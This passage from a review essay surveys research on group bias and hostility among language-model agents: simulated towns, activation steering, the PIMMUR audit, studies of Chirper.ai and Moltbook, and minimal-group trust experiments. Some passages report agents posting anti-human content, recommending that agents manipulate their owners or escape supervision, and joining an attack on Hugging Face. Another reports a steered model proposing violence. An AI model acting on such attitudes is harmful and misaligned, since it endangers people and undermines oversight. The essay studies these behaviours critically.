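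Across the town as a whole, segregation reduced the hostile rate (−0.95), and majority groups were more hostile than minority groups (0.51). Segregation and majority status also interacted strongly (1.03), so the remaining hostility in a segregated town came mainly from the majority. In the regression on individual residents, the same three effects were smaller and none was statistically significant. The finding about majorities is therefore tentative, but the ordering of the two threats held in these runs too.

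Segregation also reduced friendly contact, which had been associated with less hostility in the original town. Separating two groups might therefore prevent some attacks because the agents meet less often, but also remove the meetings that calm them down.

### Threat and hostility inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Abdurahman and colleagues looked for patterns in these numbers that corresponded to feeling threatened. They gave Mistral Small 120 short stories in which another group threatened people's safety or resources, and 120 matched stories in which it did not. They subtracted the average activations for the second set from the average for the first to get a direction for realistic threat. They found a direction for symbolic threat in the same way.

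On 300 new stories of each kind, the realistic direction separated threatening from harmless stories by 2.9 standard deviations, and the symbolic direction separated them by 1.25. The statements planted in the residents' prompts also shifted the activations in the intended directions. This is decent evidence that the model distinguishes the two kinds of threat internally and that the statements had the effect the researchers wanted.

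They made a third direction for hostility by instructing the model to react to everyday encounters with either hostility or calm and comparing the activations. Then they removed the instructions and added this direction to the model's activations while it answered new scenarios, a technique called steering. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 (friendly) to 5 (threats or violence), where 2 was neutral and 3 mildly hostile.

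| Direction added | Average rating without steering | Average rating with steering |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility | 1.63 | 4.44 |
| Realistic threat | 1.31 | 1.59 |
| Symbolic threat | 1.33 | 1.70 |

Steering the model towards hostility changed its answers dramatically. When asked how to respond to a Group B member who kept talking during a film, the unsteered model suggested asking politely and perhaps speaking to the staff, while the steered model proposed using a taser and committing murder. Adding the direction was likely to have some effect, because it came from answers the model had written when instructed to be hostile.

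The threat directions matter more for the argument because they are supposed to link a planted belief to an attack. Steering with them had a statistically clear but small effect, and the average answer stayed between friendly and neutral. The symbolic direction raised the rating slightly more than the realistic one, and symbolic statements shifted the activations further towards hostility. In the town, however, realistic threats produced more hostile acts. The internal measurements therefore support the claim that threats can push this model towards hostility, but they do not explain why danger to safety had a stronger effect in the town than danger to tradition.

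### A planted belief is not a message

Sherif's campers fought over prizes that only one side could win, but the threatened and reassured residents of the virtual town lived in the same place, and the experiment changed only what they believed about the other group. The experiment is therefore relevant to wedge messages, which often try to create a sense of danger. If a rival society convinced agents like these that another group threatened their safety, more of them would probably attack that group.

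But the experiment did not test whether a message could convince an agent that it was under threat. Abdurahman and colleagues wrote the threat into each prompt as the agent's own feeling, so the agent had no sender to distrust or claim to check. They also repeated it at every decision. A message from a rival society would have a sender and arrive alongside messages from everyone else, and an agent could ask for evidence or ignore it. The program might also drop the message the next time it summarised the agent's memory.

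The experiment also doesn't show whether alarm spreads. All 25 residents in a run had the same planted beliefs about the opposing group, so there were no calm residents for the frightened ones to persuade. Testing whether a rival society could unsettle the other 22 by reaching only three agents would require a run in which only those three start out afraid.

Even so, the results suggest that a warning that the other group will take an agent's resources is more dangerous than a complaint that it disrespects the agent's customs, and that combining them may add little. The complaint could still matter if the sender wants biased hiring or low trust rather than attacks.

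### Are the agents reciting the textbook?

The training text of language models probably includes a great deal about groups in conflict, so an agent with a label, a rival group and a feeling of being threatened might behave aggressively because that is how such stories usually go. Barrie and Törnberg (2025) make a general version of this objection in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*. Data leakage means that the answer to a test was already in the model's training text. "Observationally equivalent" means that an experiment would look the same whether agents developed a behaviour through interaction or reproduced it from their training text.

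Barrie and Törnberg challenged an experiment by Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli on the naming game. In this game, pairs of agents each choose a word, and both earn 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. After many rounds with changing partners, the whole population settles on one word without being told which. Barrie and Törnberg gave the game's instructions to 14 models and asked whether they recognised the set-up, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most of the models identified a coordination game and said that repeating a successful choice was best. Fewer, but still many, predicted the overall outcome.

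Barrie and Törnberg extend the worry to arguably every simulation in which models reproduce a known social pattern. They see no easy fix. Disguising the words would probably not hide the structure of the game. A completely new game might avoid the problem, but researchers would first have to develop a new model of human behaviour worth studying, and then show that language models behave similarly. They also note that economics students reach the textbook outcome in coordination games more often than other people do, so this kind of leakage is not unique to machines.

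Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, point out that an agent that recognises the game still can't predict which word will win. Every model they asked also answered as though it were playing against a single partner. If each agent had stuck to the first word that worked, as the models recommended, different pairs would have settled on different words and the population would never have agreed. Small committed minorities could overturn an established word, and some populations running on Llama 3.1 abandoned an agreed word without such a minority, which also doesn't look like a memorised outcome.

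That defence works well for the naming game but doesn't carry over well to group conflict. The naming game has no expected winner, whereas any reader of social psychology would expect a threatened group to turn on its rival. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that leakage may spoil other experiments, such as the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. In their informal tests, most models gave the published literature as the basis for their choices.

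Recitation is a serious problem if Abdurahman and colleagues want to learn why humans fight, because the agents may only be repeating what psychologists have already written. It matters less to someone running a population of agents, since an attack does damage whether or not the agent learned it from a textbook. But recitation would still affect when attacks are likely. Agents that reproduce a familiar pattern may need familiar cues, such as two named groups and a declared threat, and they might behave quite differently in an office system that has neither. Later work addresses the problem by scripting the history that agents see, so that researchers can vary it separately from the group labels.

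### The PIMMUR audit

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) turns such worries into a checklist for simulated societies. The name comes from six requirements:

- **Profile:** the agents differ from one another, for example in personality or background.
- **Interaction:** they respond to what others do, and not just to statistics that the researcher supplies.
- **Memory:** they keep and update an internal record over time.
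- **Minimal control:** the instructions don't push them towards the result.
- **Unawareness:** they can't work out what the experiment is testing.
- **Realism:** researchers compare the outcome with data on real people, and not only with a theory.

The September 2026 version of the audit covers 576 studies from 350 papers. Of these studies, 91.1% broke at least one requirement and only 14 (2.4%) met all six. Most did well on the first three requirements and badly on the rest. When the auditors showed the instructions to six recent models, they identified the purpose of the simulation in 65.2% of cases. Older models did so in 50.8% of cases in a smaller pilot, so the problem may get worse as models improve.

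Of the 35 studies of polarisation and echo chambers in the audit, fewer than half of those with enough information to assess met the minimal-control requirement, and the same share met the unawareness requirement. The results were worse for games about dividing money, which are much like minimal-group experiments. Of the 16 studies of bargaining and division, none that could be assessed met the unawareness requirement.

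The headline figure sounds worse than it is. A finding can be true even if the study fails one of the six requirements, and the audit is aimed at claims about human society. The audit also used language models to check the instructions for steering. Their verdicts agreed only moderately with human ones, and they tended to flag even ordinary personality descriptions.

The virtual town does fairly well against this list. Its residents have different personalities, meet each other and remember what happened. The planted threats are heavy-handed, but the audit allows an experimenter to assign a trait when its effect is the research question. The town is weakest on unawareness, because a prompt that keeps mentioning Group A, Group B and a feeling of threat makes the experiment's purpose fairly easy to guess.

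The auditors' attempts to repeat five published experiments with better designs are more informative than the percentages. In an experiment on fake news, the original instructions told agents to show confirmation bias, and an average of 56% of them came to believe the false story. Without that instruction, the figure fell to 33%. This matches the result of Chuang and colleagues, whose agents also polarised only when steered towards it. But in an experiment on how social networks grow, a few agents still collected a large share of the links after the redesign.

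The experiment closest to group division tested an old theory that friendships settle into balanced patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. In the original set-up, agents received a list of who was friends with whom, and 60.7% of groups of three ended up balanced. The auditors then had the agents work out the relationships from conversation, which also made the purpose of the study harder to guess, and the share fell to 34.4%. When they tested the changes separately, hiding the purpose had by far the largest effect.

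In the original version, agents often cited the theory by name in their reasoning. In the redesigned one, an agent that was friends with two enemies typically noticed the tension and stayed friends with both.

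## Groups and hostility on platforms where agents post, 2025 to 2026

On public platforms for agents, owners choose their agents' settings and nobody assigns the agents to opposing groups, unlike in the virtual town, where researchers assigned the groups and wrote the threats. Researchers have studied two of these platforms in detail, Chirper.ai and Moltbook. Both contain hostile posts, many of them about humans, but there is little evidence that agents there form factions against one another.

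### Homophily and hostility on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai works like X, except that every user is a language-model agent. Most agents have a persona, called a "backstory", and all can post, reply and follow one another. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million English posts by 32,000 agents from April 2023 to May 2024. The paper appeared in March 2026 at EACL, a peer-reviewed conference on computational linguistics, and by then the models behind the posts were several generations old.

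To measure homophily, the researchers turned each agent's posts into a list of numbers representing their average meaning, and compared the lists. Agents were 1.22 times as similar to others in their own cluster of the follow network as to random agents outside it. They were on average 1.91 times as similar to the agents they followed as to those they did not follow.

Connected agents also became about six times more similar over a year. Similarity also rose among 4,805 agents that had no backstory. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence, but the whole platform may also have drifted towards a common style, which would make unconnected agents more alike too. An automatic detector did recognise later posts as machine-written more easily.

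For politics, they kept 1,988 agents that had written at least five political posts and leaned clearly one way, 1,678 of them liberal and 310 conservative. They then compared the follow network with published figures for people:

| Measure | Chirper.ai | Human networks | Sign of stronger division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | 0.78 | 0.33 to 0.42 | Higher |
| Links across groups | 0.34 | 0.53 | Lower |
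| Links within groups | 1.23 | 1.40 | Higher |
| Assortativity | 0.13 | 0.58 | Higher |

The agents appear more divided than people on the first two measures and less divided on the last two. Assortativity is 0 when agents follow each other without regard to politics and 1 when they follow only their own side, so 0.13 is a weak tendency to follow their own side. The high polarisation score may partly come from leaving out agents without a clear leaning. None of the four measures shows how liberal and conservative agents treated each other.

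About 31% of the agents wrote at least one toxic post, meaning one that scored above 0.5 on Perspective. This criterion was easy to meet, since the average agent wrote more than 200 posts. Toxic agents barely clustered, with an assortativity of 0.064 compared with 0.125 to 0.150 in two human networks.

Humans were a major theme of the toxic posts, with hashtags such as #KillAllHumans, although #SaveHumanity also appeared. When Hashemi and Macy scored each agent's average attitude to humans from −1 to +1, the scores clustered at both ends, which they call polarisation. But an agent with only one post about humans can only score −1, 0 or +1, so agents with few posts could produce much of this pattern.

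Finally, the researchers tested a prompt that tells an agent to think about the harm a post might do before sharing it. They asked 500 agents with a history of toxic posts whether they would share one of those posts again, and gave half of them the reminder. Agents with the reminder were 43% less willing. The test recorded only what the agents said they would do, and agents could infer the right answer from the reminder. Repeating the test to measure what agents actually post would be worthwhile, because the reminder is easy to add.

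### Communities on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like site for agents with topic communities called "submolts", opened in late January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined ten public datasets covering the site's first month, with 148,335 agents, about a million posts and three million comments.

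Agents formed communities, at least in the sense that posts in the same submolt (a topic community) looked alike. Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts and used a language model to check whether each group followed a recognisable convention. Of the 189 submolts with enough posts, 130 had at least one such convention. But 65.6% of posts received no comment, and only 2.9% of pairs commented on each other's posts. About 86% of agents took part in only one submolt, so most had little contact with any other community.

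The closest thing to a clash between groups was a dispute over spam. A token-trading scheme called mbc-20 filled the site with machine-readable posts, which made up 96% of all posts on 9 February. The researchers found 886 posts discussing this in submolts unrelated to trading, and 305 of them were complaints. Among the submolts that discussed the spam, complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 that had received it and 30 of the 60 that had not. Feng and colleagues interpret the complaints as agents defending shared norms, but the agents may equally have been objecting to the spam itself, regardless of who sent it.

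Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, came closer to testing for in-group favouritism. They asked whether submolts gave less attention to posts by outsiders, using about a million posts collected up to April 2026. Since they had no full membership lists, they estimated how much an agent belonged to a submolt from its earlier activity there:

activity = log(1 + posts and comments) + log(1 + active days)

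An agent's affinity to a submolt is its activity there divided by its total activity across all submolts. Suppose an agent has made 20 contributions over five days in one submolt and two on a single day in another. Its activity is about 4.84 in the first and 1.79 in the second, so its affinities are 0.73 and 0.27.

Posts by agents with low affinity for a submolt received more comments than posts by regulars, but they were also longer and often ended with a question. When Xu and colleagues compared each agent only with its own average, posting somewhere unfamiliar no longer had a consistent effect on comments. This is evidence that agents don't generally ignore outsiders. It doesn't rule out hostility, because the counts include angry comments as well as friendly ones. Submolts also divide agents by topic, which may matter less to them than a rivalry would.

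Conflict between individual agents did occur, but Feng and colleagues found that it was less common in comments than on Reddit, and most hostile comments received no reply. However, 13.7% of the comments on hostile posts were hostile, compared with 3.6% on other posts. They describe this as contagion, though a contentious topic could also provoke both the post and the comments. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) cautions that links between posts and replies do not show what caused them.

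### "We agents" and humans

On Moltbook, the out-group in hostile posts is usually humans and the institutions that control AI. Open hostility to humans was rare in the site's first nine days, however. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) used keywords to class 9.92% of posts from that period as pro-human and 0.47% as anti-human. Keywords are a crude guide to attitude, and the site's own instructions encouraged agents to write about helping "your human".

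Xu and colleagues looked for general claims about humans and found about one such sentence for every hundred posts. Of the 5,248 that judged humans on competence, morality, friendliness or autonomy, about 73% were negative. Most concerned competence, for example by complaining that humans are slow or fail to notice things. A small number of posts recommended manipulating owners or escaping their supervision, and some of these received supportive replies. Agents often used "people" to mean other agents, so the team had to exclude many of those sentences from the search.

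In another sample, a few agents wrote most of the posts expressing a group identity. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, studied 15 days in April and May 2026. They looked for posts in which an agent identified with AI agents as a group and did at least two of three things: claim a shared situation, distinguish agents from others, or say what agents are owed or what threatens them. Only 26 of the 227 agents in the main analysis wrote any such post, and five agents wrote 62% of them. The others these agents named were mostly AI companies, regulators and humans in general.

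All 20 of the strong group claims prompted by news about security breaches included a claim of a threat to agents, compared with 56% of those in posts unrelated to news. This fits the emphasis on threat in the virtual town, but the comparison group has only about nine claims, and posts about breaches would mention threats anyway. The coding was also uncertain. A second language model checked 50 posts that the first had counted as strong claims and agreed on only 19.

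A handful of busy accounts can supply most of a platform's "us and them" language, so a rival society could probably do the same from outside. But Cha and Kim found that the strong claims attracted no extra comments, and Xu and colleagues found that insulting names for humans, such as "meatbags", spread only modestly. Of 36 posts that used these names and received comments, 11 had a comment that repeated them, and five of the commenters had not used them before.

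### How much people wrote or steered

*When Agents Talk* (2026) describes the text files in which owners of Moltbook agents set their agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules. An exposed database also let anyone post as any agent, according to a 404 Media investigation cited in *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents the site claimed to have.

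Li used the timing of posts to try to distinguish scheduled posting from human intervention. For each of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, he divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.3. He classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this measure, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear.

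These percentages are rough because a technical fault can make an autonomous agent post irregularly, and an owner can write a hostile persona and then let it post on schedule. Li's main check on the method uses a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which owners had to log their agents in again. Li describes the result inconsistently, writing in one passage that the irregular agents returned first and in another that the regular ones did.

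Anti-human posts fell from 0.43% of all posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, which Li takes as a sign that the posts depended on people. Fading novelty might explain some of the fall, but agents that had turned against humans by themselves would be unlikely to have dropped the subject so quickly.

The most popular rebellious posts look even less spontaneous. Zhang and colleagues list the four highest-scoring posts on the site, three of which urged agents towards "awakening" or autonomy. Li identifies the accounts behind those three, EnronEnjoyer, SlimeZone and MilkMan, as part of a coordinated bot farm of four accounts. The four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments in Li's data, almost all on one day, and often commented on the same post within seconds of each other. The three posts' high scores are therefore poor evidence that other agents agreed with them.

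### What the records can establish

Records from these platforms are good evidence of what agents posted, how often, and whom they answered, but much weaker evidence of why. When an agent attacks humans, its owner may have written a hostile persona or typed the post. The agent may also be reproducing stories about rebellious machines from its training text (the same objection applies to simulations), or it may have picked up the hostility from other agents. All four can produce the same post, but only the last would be a group turning hostile through its own interactions.

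Hashemi and Macy trained a model to predict whether an agent leaned for or against humans. When the model was given only the backstory in the agent's persona, its accuracy, measured by F1 score, was 80.1 out of 100. Adding the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours raised the score to 83.3. Hashemi and Macy conclude that social interactions are critical for understanding such agents, but a gain of about three points is small, and part of it may reflect agents' choice of similar neighbours.

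On Moltbook, Feng and colleagues found that only 5.8% of posts closely matched the agent's public description of itself. That description can differ from the private file that shapes the agent's behaviour, so the low figure does not show that agents had stopped following their owners' instructions. In a review of earlier work, *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reports that behaviour depended mainly on the private file and much less on social feedback.

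METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July. This is evidence that large groups of agents can organise themselves, but not that they divide into groups hostile to each other.

Agents in the platform studies also gave up almost nothing by commenting or following, and nobody asked them to divide anything valuable between insiders and outsiders. To test whether a group label changes agents' behaviour, researchers need to compare agents whose prompts are otherwise identical. To test whether messages can divide agents, they need to control what the agents read, as in a later polarisation experiment built on Moltbook records.

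## Arbitrary labels that change whom agents reward, trust and believe, 2026

Agents on public platforms differ in owner, persona and history, so it is hard to tell how much of their behaviour comes from belonging to a group. In several 2026 experiments, researchers removed most of those differences by giving agents nearly identical prompts. They varied the information about groups and measured how the agents divided points, built trust or chose between conflicting answers. The agents favoured their own side on all three measures, although some effects were small and the belief experiment used similar and dissimilar personas instead of arbitrary labels.

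### Dividing points with agents and with humans

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, stayed close to Tajfel's original procedure. They split 64 agents into two groups and had each agent divide points between two recipients by picking a column from a matrix like his. In the double-penalty, equal-penalty and half-penalty versions of the matrix, each extra point for the in-group recipient took two points, one point or half a point from the out-group recipient.

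An agent might prefer one end of a matrix for reasons unrelated to groups, such as a larger total. Wang and colleagues therefore also had agents divide points between two insiders or two outsiders, and used those choices as a baseline. When agents divided points between an insider and an outsider, their choices shifted towards the insider. The shift was statistically significant in all three versions, so it was probably not due to chance, but a significant shift can still be small.

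The double-penalty version is the most convincing, because favouring the insider there reduces the total, and an agent trying to hand out as many points as possible would have done the opposite. But like a ten-point split, the task can't separate a wish to help insiders from a wish to hold outsiders back. Wang and colleagues describe both favouritism and "derogation" of the out-group, but their matrices only show that agents treated insiders better than outsiders.

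In a second setting, the agents were told that the other group was entirely human. The shift towards insiders disappeared in all three versions, and the agents chose columns near the middle, much as they did for two members of the same group. No humans took part, so the change came from the description alone.

Wang and colleagues explain this by proposing that models absorb a general habit of favouring "us" from human writing, and separately learn a norm of treating humans well, which restrains the habit when they recognise a human. This is plausible, but the members of the other group were now both outsiders and humans, so a simple preference for humans could have cancelled out the preference for insiders without any norm about fairness. A test in which both groups contained humans and agents would help to separate these explanations.

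Wang and colleagues also found that changing an agent's belief about whether its counterpart was human removed this restraint. A population made up only of agents would have no humans to trigger it.

Agents on Moltbook wrote far more negative than positive judgements of humans, yet the agents in this experiment divided points evenly with a group they believed to be human. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and prompts differed, but they suggest that the tone agents use about a group doesn't reliably predict how much they will give it.

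### One-shot choices and refusals

Lee followed a May 2026 simulation of 20 agents with a simpler experiment in September, *Toward a social psychology of AI*. Chen (2026) reports in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* that Lee sorted agents into arbitrary groups and had each one make a single allocation to peers it had never dealt with. Lee concludes in the subtitle that the agents "reproduce human-like minimal-group bias". The deciding agent had nothing to lose in this task, and Chen found that such tasks inflate the effect of a label.

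*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tried the minimal-group task on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with 160 attempts in each condition, and the model sometimes refused to take part. With no persona, it declined 23.8% of the time in one condition and 14.4% in a second. The rates were 2.5% and 0% with an agreeable persona, and 1.9% and 3.1% with a disagreeable one.

That is about 38 refusals out of 160, compared with three or four. The average favouritism of the agents without a persona therefore covers only the three quarters of attempts in which the model agreed to divide the points. If the model tends to refuse when it would otherwise favour one group, comparing these agents with the others will make a persona look more harmful than it is. Alternatively, the persona may really make the model less restrained. The average alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is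 right.

### Trust over 500 turns

The 20 agents in Lee's May simulation met one random pair at a time over 500 turns, so small preferences had time to build up. Lee ran the simulation with six open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards. The runs came in three conditions:

- hidden labels, where an agent's prompt did not show which group its peer belonged to;
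- visible labels, where the prompt named the groups of the agent, the peer it faced and everyone else;
- visible labels with limited cooperation, where each agent could cooperate or offer an alliance only twice in every ten of its own turns.

Each model went through each condition 20 times with different random draws, for a total of 360 runs. Lee measured an agent's bias as its average trust in the nine other members of its group minus its average trust in the ten outsiders, with trust scored from 0 to 1.

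| Model | Bias, hidden labels | Bias, visible labels | Bias, limited cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −0.003 | +0.100 | +0.062 |
| Falcon 3 10B | −0.002 | +0.046 | +0.043 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | −0.003 | +0.038 | +0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.002 | +0.033 | +0.009 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.006 | +0.033 | +0.031 |
| OLMo 2 7B | −0.005 | +0.014 | 0.000 |

Visible labels raised the bias significantly in every model, but the size of the effect varied a lot. OLMo's average of +0.014 is smaller than the typical difference between runs (0.022), so some of its runs probably showed no favouritism or a slight preference for outsiders.

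When labels were hidden, the agents had practically no way to tell who belonged to which group, so they could hardly favour insiders. The near-zero bias in this condition shows that the program works as intended. Lee takes it as support for Turner's idea that a category matters only when it is salient, but it doesn't show that agents ignore a group they know about when they have no particular reason to think of it.

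A fourth condition comes closer to testing salience. With visible labels, the prompt contained up to 21 group labels, because it listed every agent's group beside its trust score. Lee removed the labels from that list and left only the two at the top, for the agent itself and the peer it was facing. The bias remained significant in all six models but shrank to between 34% (Llama) and 80% (Mistral) of its previous size. So mentioning each side's group once was enough to produce some favouritism, and repeating the labels usually increased it.

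In a Qwen3 run, an agent in the Kappa group, whose persona was "diplomatic and fair", showed this favouritism on two consecutive turns. It gave a neutral greeting to a member of the Tilon group, then complimented a fellow Kappa, though its trust in both peers was exactly 0.50.

### How small differences add up

Most acts changed the trust scores of both agents:

| Act | Actor's trust in the peer | Peer's trust in the actor |
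|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Compliment | +0.15 | +0.15 |
| Offer of alliance, if accepted | +0.10 | +0.10 |
| Neutral reply | 0 | 0 |
| Gossip about a third agent | −0.05 | 0 |
| Criticise | −0.15 | −0.15 |

Gossip also lowered the listener's trust in the agent it was about by 0.05. A peer accepted an alliance only if its own trust was above 0.55.

Under these rules, Llama's different treatment of insiders and outsiders produced a difference in trust. When labels were visible, the share of its turns containing a compliment was 11.9 percentage points higher with insiders than with outsiders, and its other replies were mostly neutral. Each compliment adds 0.15 to trust, so an average encounter with an insider added about 0.119 × 0.15 ≈ 0.018 more trust than one with an outsider.

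Twenty agents form 190 pairs, so in 500 turns each pair met about 500 ÷ 190 ≈ 2.6 times. Since a compliment raises both agents' scores, it doesn't matter which of them was acting. The expected bias is therefore

2.6 × 0.018 ≈ 0.047

compared with the +0.033 that Lee observed. One reason for the shortfall is that trust can't rise above 1. Scores start at 0.5, so a pair reaches the maximum at the fourth compliment, and further compliments between them have no effect.

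Lee's conversion is about 0.012 of bias per percentage point of difference after 500 turns, about three times what the rules imply. It would predict a bias of 0.14 for Llama, more than four times the observed value. Lee's check appears to work better only because it combines Llama's smaller difference under limited cooperation (5.3 points) with its bias from the runs without the limit.

The bias was still growing at turn 500, and Lee expects longer runs to produce greater inequality. Under the simulation's rules, however, the gap would eventually close, because Llama still complimented outsiders in roughly four out of five encounters and almost never criticised anyone, so nearly every score would reach 1. Lasting inequality would require trust that fades over time, a fixed supply of trust, or some benefit that early favourites keep. The simulation had none of these features, though real systems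 that allocate work may well have them.

Lee's abstract and main text also disagree about how differently agents treated the two groups. The abstract gives a range of 5 to 16 percentage points per turn, and the main text gives 6 to 30. The ranges seem to come from different conditions. This table shows the largest difference for any single act:

| Model | Visible labels | Limited cooperation |
|---|---|---|
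| Qwen3 8B | 30.1 | 16.3 |
| Falcon 3 10B | 13.8 | 13.5 |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 13.7 | 6.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.0 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.9 | 5.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 6.3 | 0.5 |

The main text's range, 6 to 30 points, fits the runs with visible labels and is the right one for the effect of a visible label alone. The abstract's range fits the runs with limited cooperation, but only for five of the six models, because OLMo treated the groups almost identically in those runs.

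### Favouritism without hostility

Lee's agents could attack outsiders through criticism or gossip on every turn, but neither became more common in any model when the labels were visible. Under limited cooperation, the two acts occurred in no more than about 0.1% of turns with either group. The agents favoured insiders by giving them more compliments and cooperation, and gave outsiders more neutral replies. This fits Brewer's distinction between favouritism and hostility.

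In the Falcon runs, average trust was 0.671 when labels were hidden. With visible labels, trust within groups was practically the same (0.670), but trust across groups was only 0.624. The labels in Falcon therefore slowed the growth of trust towards the other group without increasing trust within groups, even though no agent had done anything hostile.

This kind of bias is also hard to notice. In the Llama runs, the overall share of any one act differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between hidden and visible labels. An operator who counted compliments and criticisms would see almost no change, and would have to record who received each act to find the bias.

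The agents didn't clearly split into factions either. Lee linked two agents whenever their average trust in each other was at least 0.6, then measured whether the links ran mainly within groups (assortativity). Assortativity was slightly positive for Qwen3 (0.093) and Falcon (0.083), indicating a weak tendency to cluster by label, and slightly negative for the other four models.

Different instructions could bring out more negative behaviour. In an earlier set of 360 runs, Lee told agents that they belonged to named groups, that sticking together could give them an advantage, and that competition between the groups mattered. Llama, Mistral and Gemma gave compliments in 98% to 99% of turns, which left little room for bias. Qwen3 hardly ever gossiped in the main runs, which had neutral instructions, but in these earlier runs its gossip rate was 7.4 percentage points higher in encounters with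 outsiders than with insiders.

Lee prints one example, in which a Tilon agent told a Kappa agent that a third agent had been careless with resources. Based on how the program assigned labels, the third agent was also a Kappa. The remark therefore lowered one outsider's trust in another, which is roughly how a wedge message works. One example doesn't show that Qwen3 usually gossiped about outsiders. Its instructions had encouraged it to think about competition, but nobody had told it to spread rumours.

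These runs don't rule out obedience to the prompt as the main explanation. Lee argues that they do, because instructions about competition usually made the bias weaker, but three of the models complimented everyone, which left no room for favouritism. A model can also treat a bare label as a hint that groups are supposed to matter. In one of the ordinary runs, Qwen3 justified a neutral reply by saying that the two agents came from "rival groups", although the prompt hadn't mentioned any rivalry.

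That remark comes from a set of runs in which Lee recorded the reason agents gave for each act. The agents mentioned Kappa or Tilon in 6.9% to 30.5% of their reasons when labels were visible, and in about 1% or less when labels were hidden. Lee concludes that the agents deliberately took group membership into account. But the required format put the act first and the reason last. Since a language model produces text in order, the written reason could not have influenced the choice and may be a justification made up afterwards.

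### Scarcity did not strengthen the bias

Sherif's realistic conflict theory suggests that shortages make groups more hostile to each other. In Lee's runs with limited cooperation, however, the average bias was lower in all six models. Lee tested only for an increase, so it is unclear how many of these decreases were more than chance. The only change in the expected direction was in Falcon's trust network, which clustered slightly more by label (0.105, up from 0.083).

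The rules explain part of the decrease. Once an agent had used up its two costly acts, the program turned any further attempt into a neutral reply, so Qwen3 could no longer favour insiders as much through cooperation. This can't explain the result for Llama, which hardly ever cooperated but whose bias still fell from 0.033 to 0.009. Llama responded to the limit by giving compliments in about 93% of its turns, up from 85%, which benefited outsiders too.

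The experiment is a weak test of Sherif's theory, however, because the groups were not competing for a prize, as Lee acknowledges. Each agent had its own allowance, so an agent that spent nothing on outsiders did not leave more for others in its group. In the virtual town of Abdurahman and colleagues, the agents that became more hostile had been told that the other group threatened their safety and livelihood. Lee's agents had a limit on how much they could give but faced no such threat, so the two results are compatible.

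Even with the limit, the deciding agent still had no real stake, because it gained nothing by keeping an offer of cooperation unused. Lee's results therefore show that a label can influence whom agents favour when doing so takes little or no sacrifice, which matters when agents choose whom to work with. They don't show that agents would give anything up for their group.

### Believing a similar peer over a correct one

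Group membership may also affect which information an agent accepts. Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Tribe*, tested this with three agents and a multiple-choice question. The first agent answered the question alone. It then saw the answers of two peers, one with a persona similar to its own and one with a dissimilar persona, and chose a final answer. The researchers set the peers' answers and varied the order in which they appeared.

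In one example, the deciding agent is a 35-year-old software engineer. A 34-year-old data scientist says the capital of France is London, and a 28-year-old artist says it is Paris. The real questions were much harder and came from seven standard test sets. In some trials the similar peer was right, in others the dissimilar peer was right, and in others the two gave different wrong answers.

Lei and colleagues took their starting personas from a large public collection and had a language model write six variations of each, ranging from "completely unrelated" (similarity 0) to "almost same" (similarity 1). They counted the three most similar variations as in-group and the rest as out-group. The persona gap is the in-group peer's similarity minus the out-group peer's. In the example above, if the data scientist's similarity were 0.8 and the artist's 0.2, the gap would be 0.6.

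The table shows how often three models gave a wrong final answer on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic and professional knowledge, when the gap was at its maximum of 1:

| Model | Similar peer right | Dissimilar peer right | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 42.0% | 47.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13.9% | 39.8% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.9% | 50.2% | 71.9% |

The agents had access to a correct answer in both of the first two columns, but they made about three times as many mistakes when it came from the dissimilar peer. DeepSeek-V3 did no better with one correct dissimilar peer than with two wrong peers. Qwen3 made more mistakes than any other model in the middle column, but it made considerably more when neither peer was right, so a correct dissimilar peer did help it.

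The preference almost vanished when the peers' personas were about equally similar to the agent's own. With a similarity gap of 0.2, GPT-4o was wrong 27.1% of the time when the more similar peer was right and 28.1% when the less similar peer was right. Qwen3 did slightly better when the less similar peer was right. The large differences therefore depend on one peer's persona being nearly identical to the agent's and the other's being completely different.

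Similarity mattered less when an agent saw only one peer and that peer was wrong. A wrong answer from a similar peer raised GPT-4o's error rate on MMLU-Pro by 20.1 percentage points, and one from a dissimilar peer raised it by 14.2. For Qwen3, the increases were 44.0 and 41.4 points. Most of the harm came from agents accepting a wrong answer from any peer, and a similar persona added a smaller amount.

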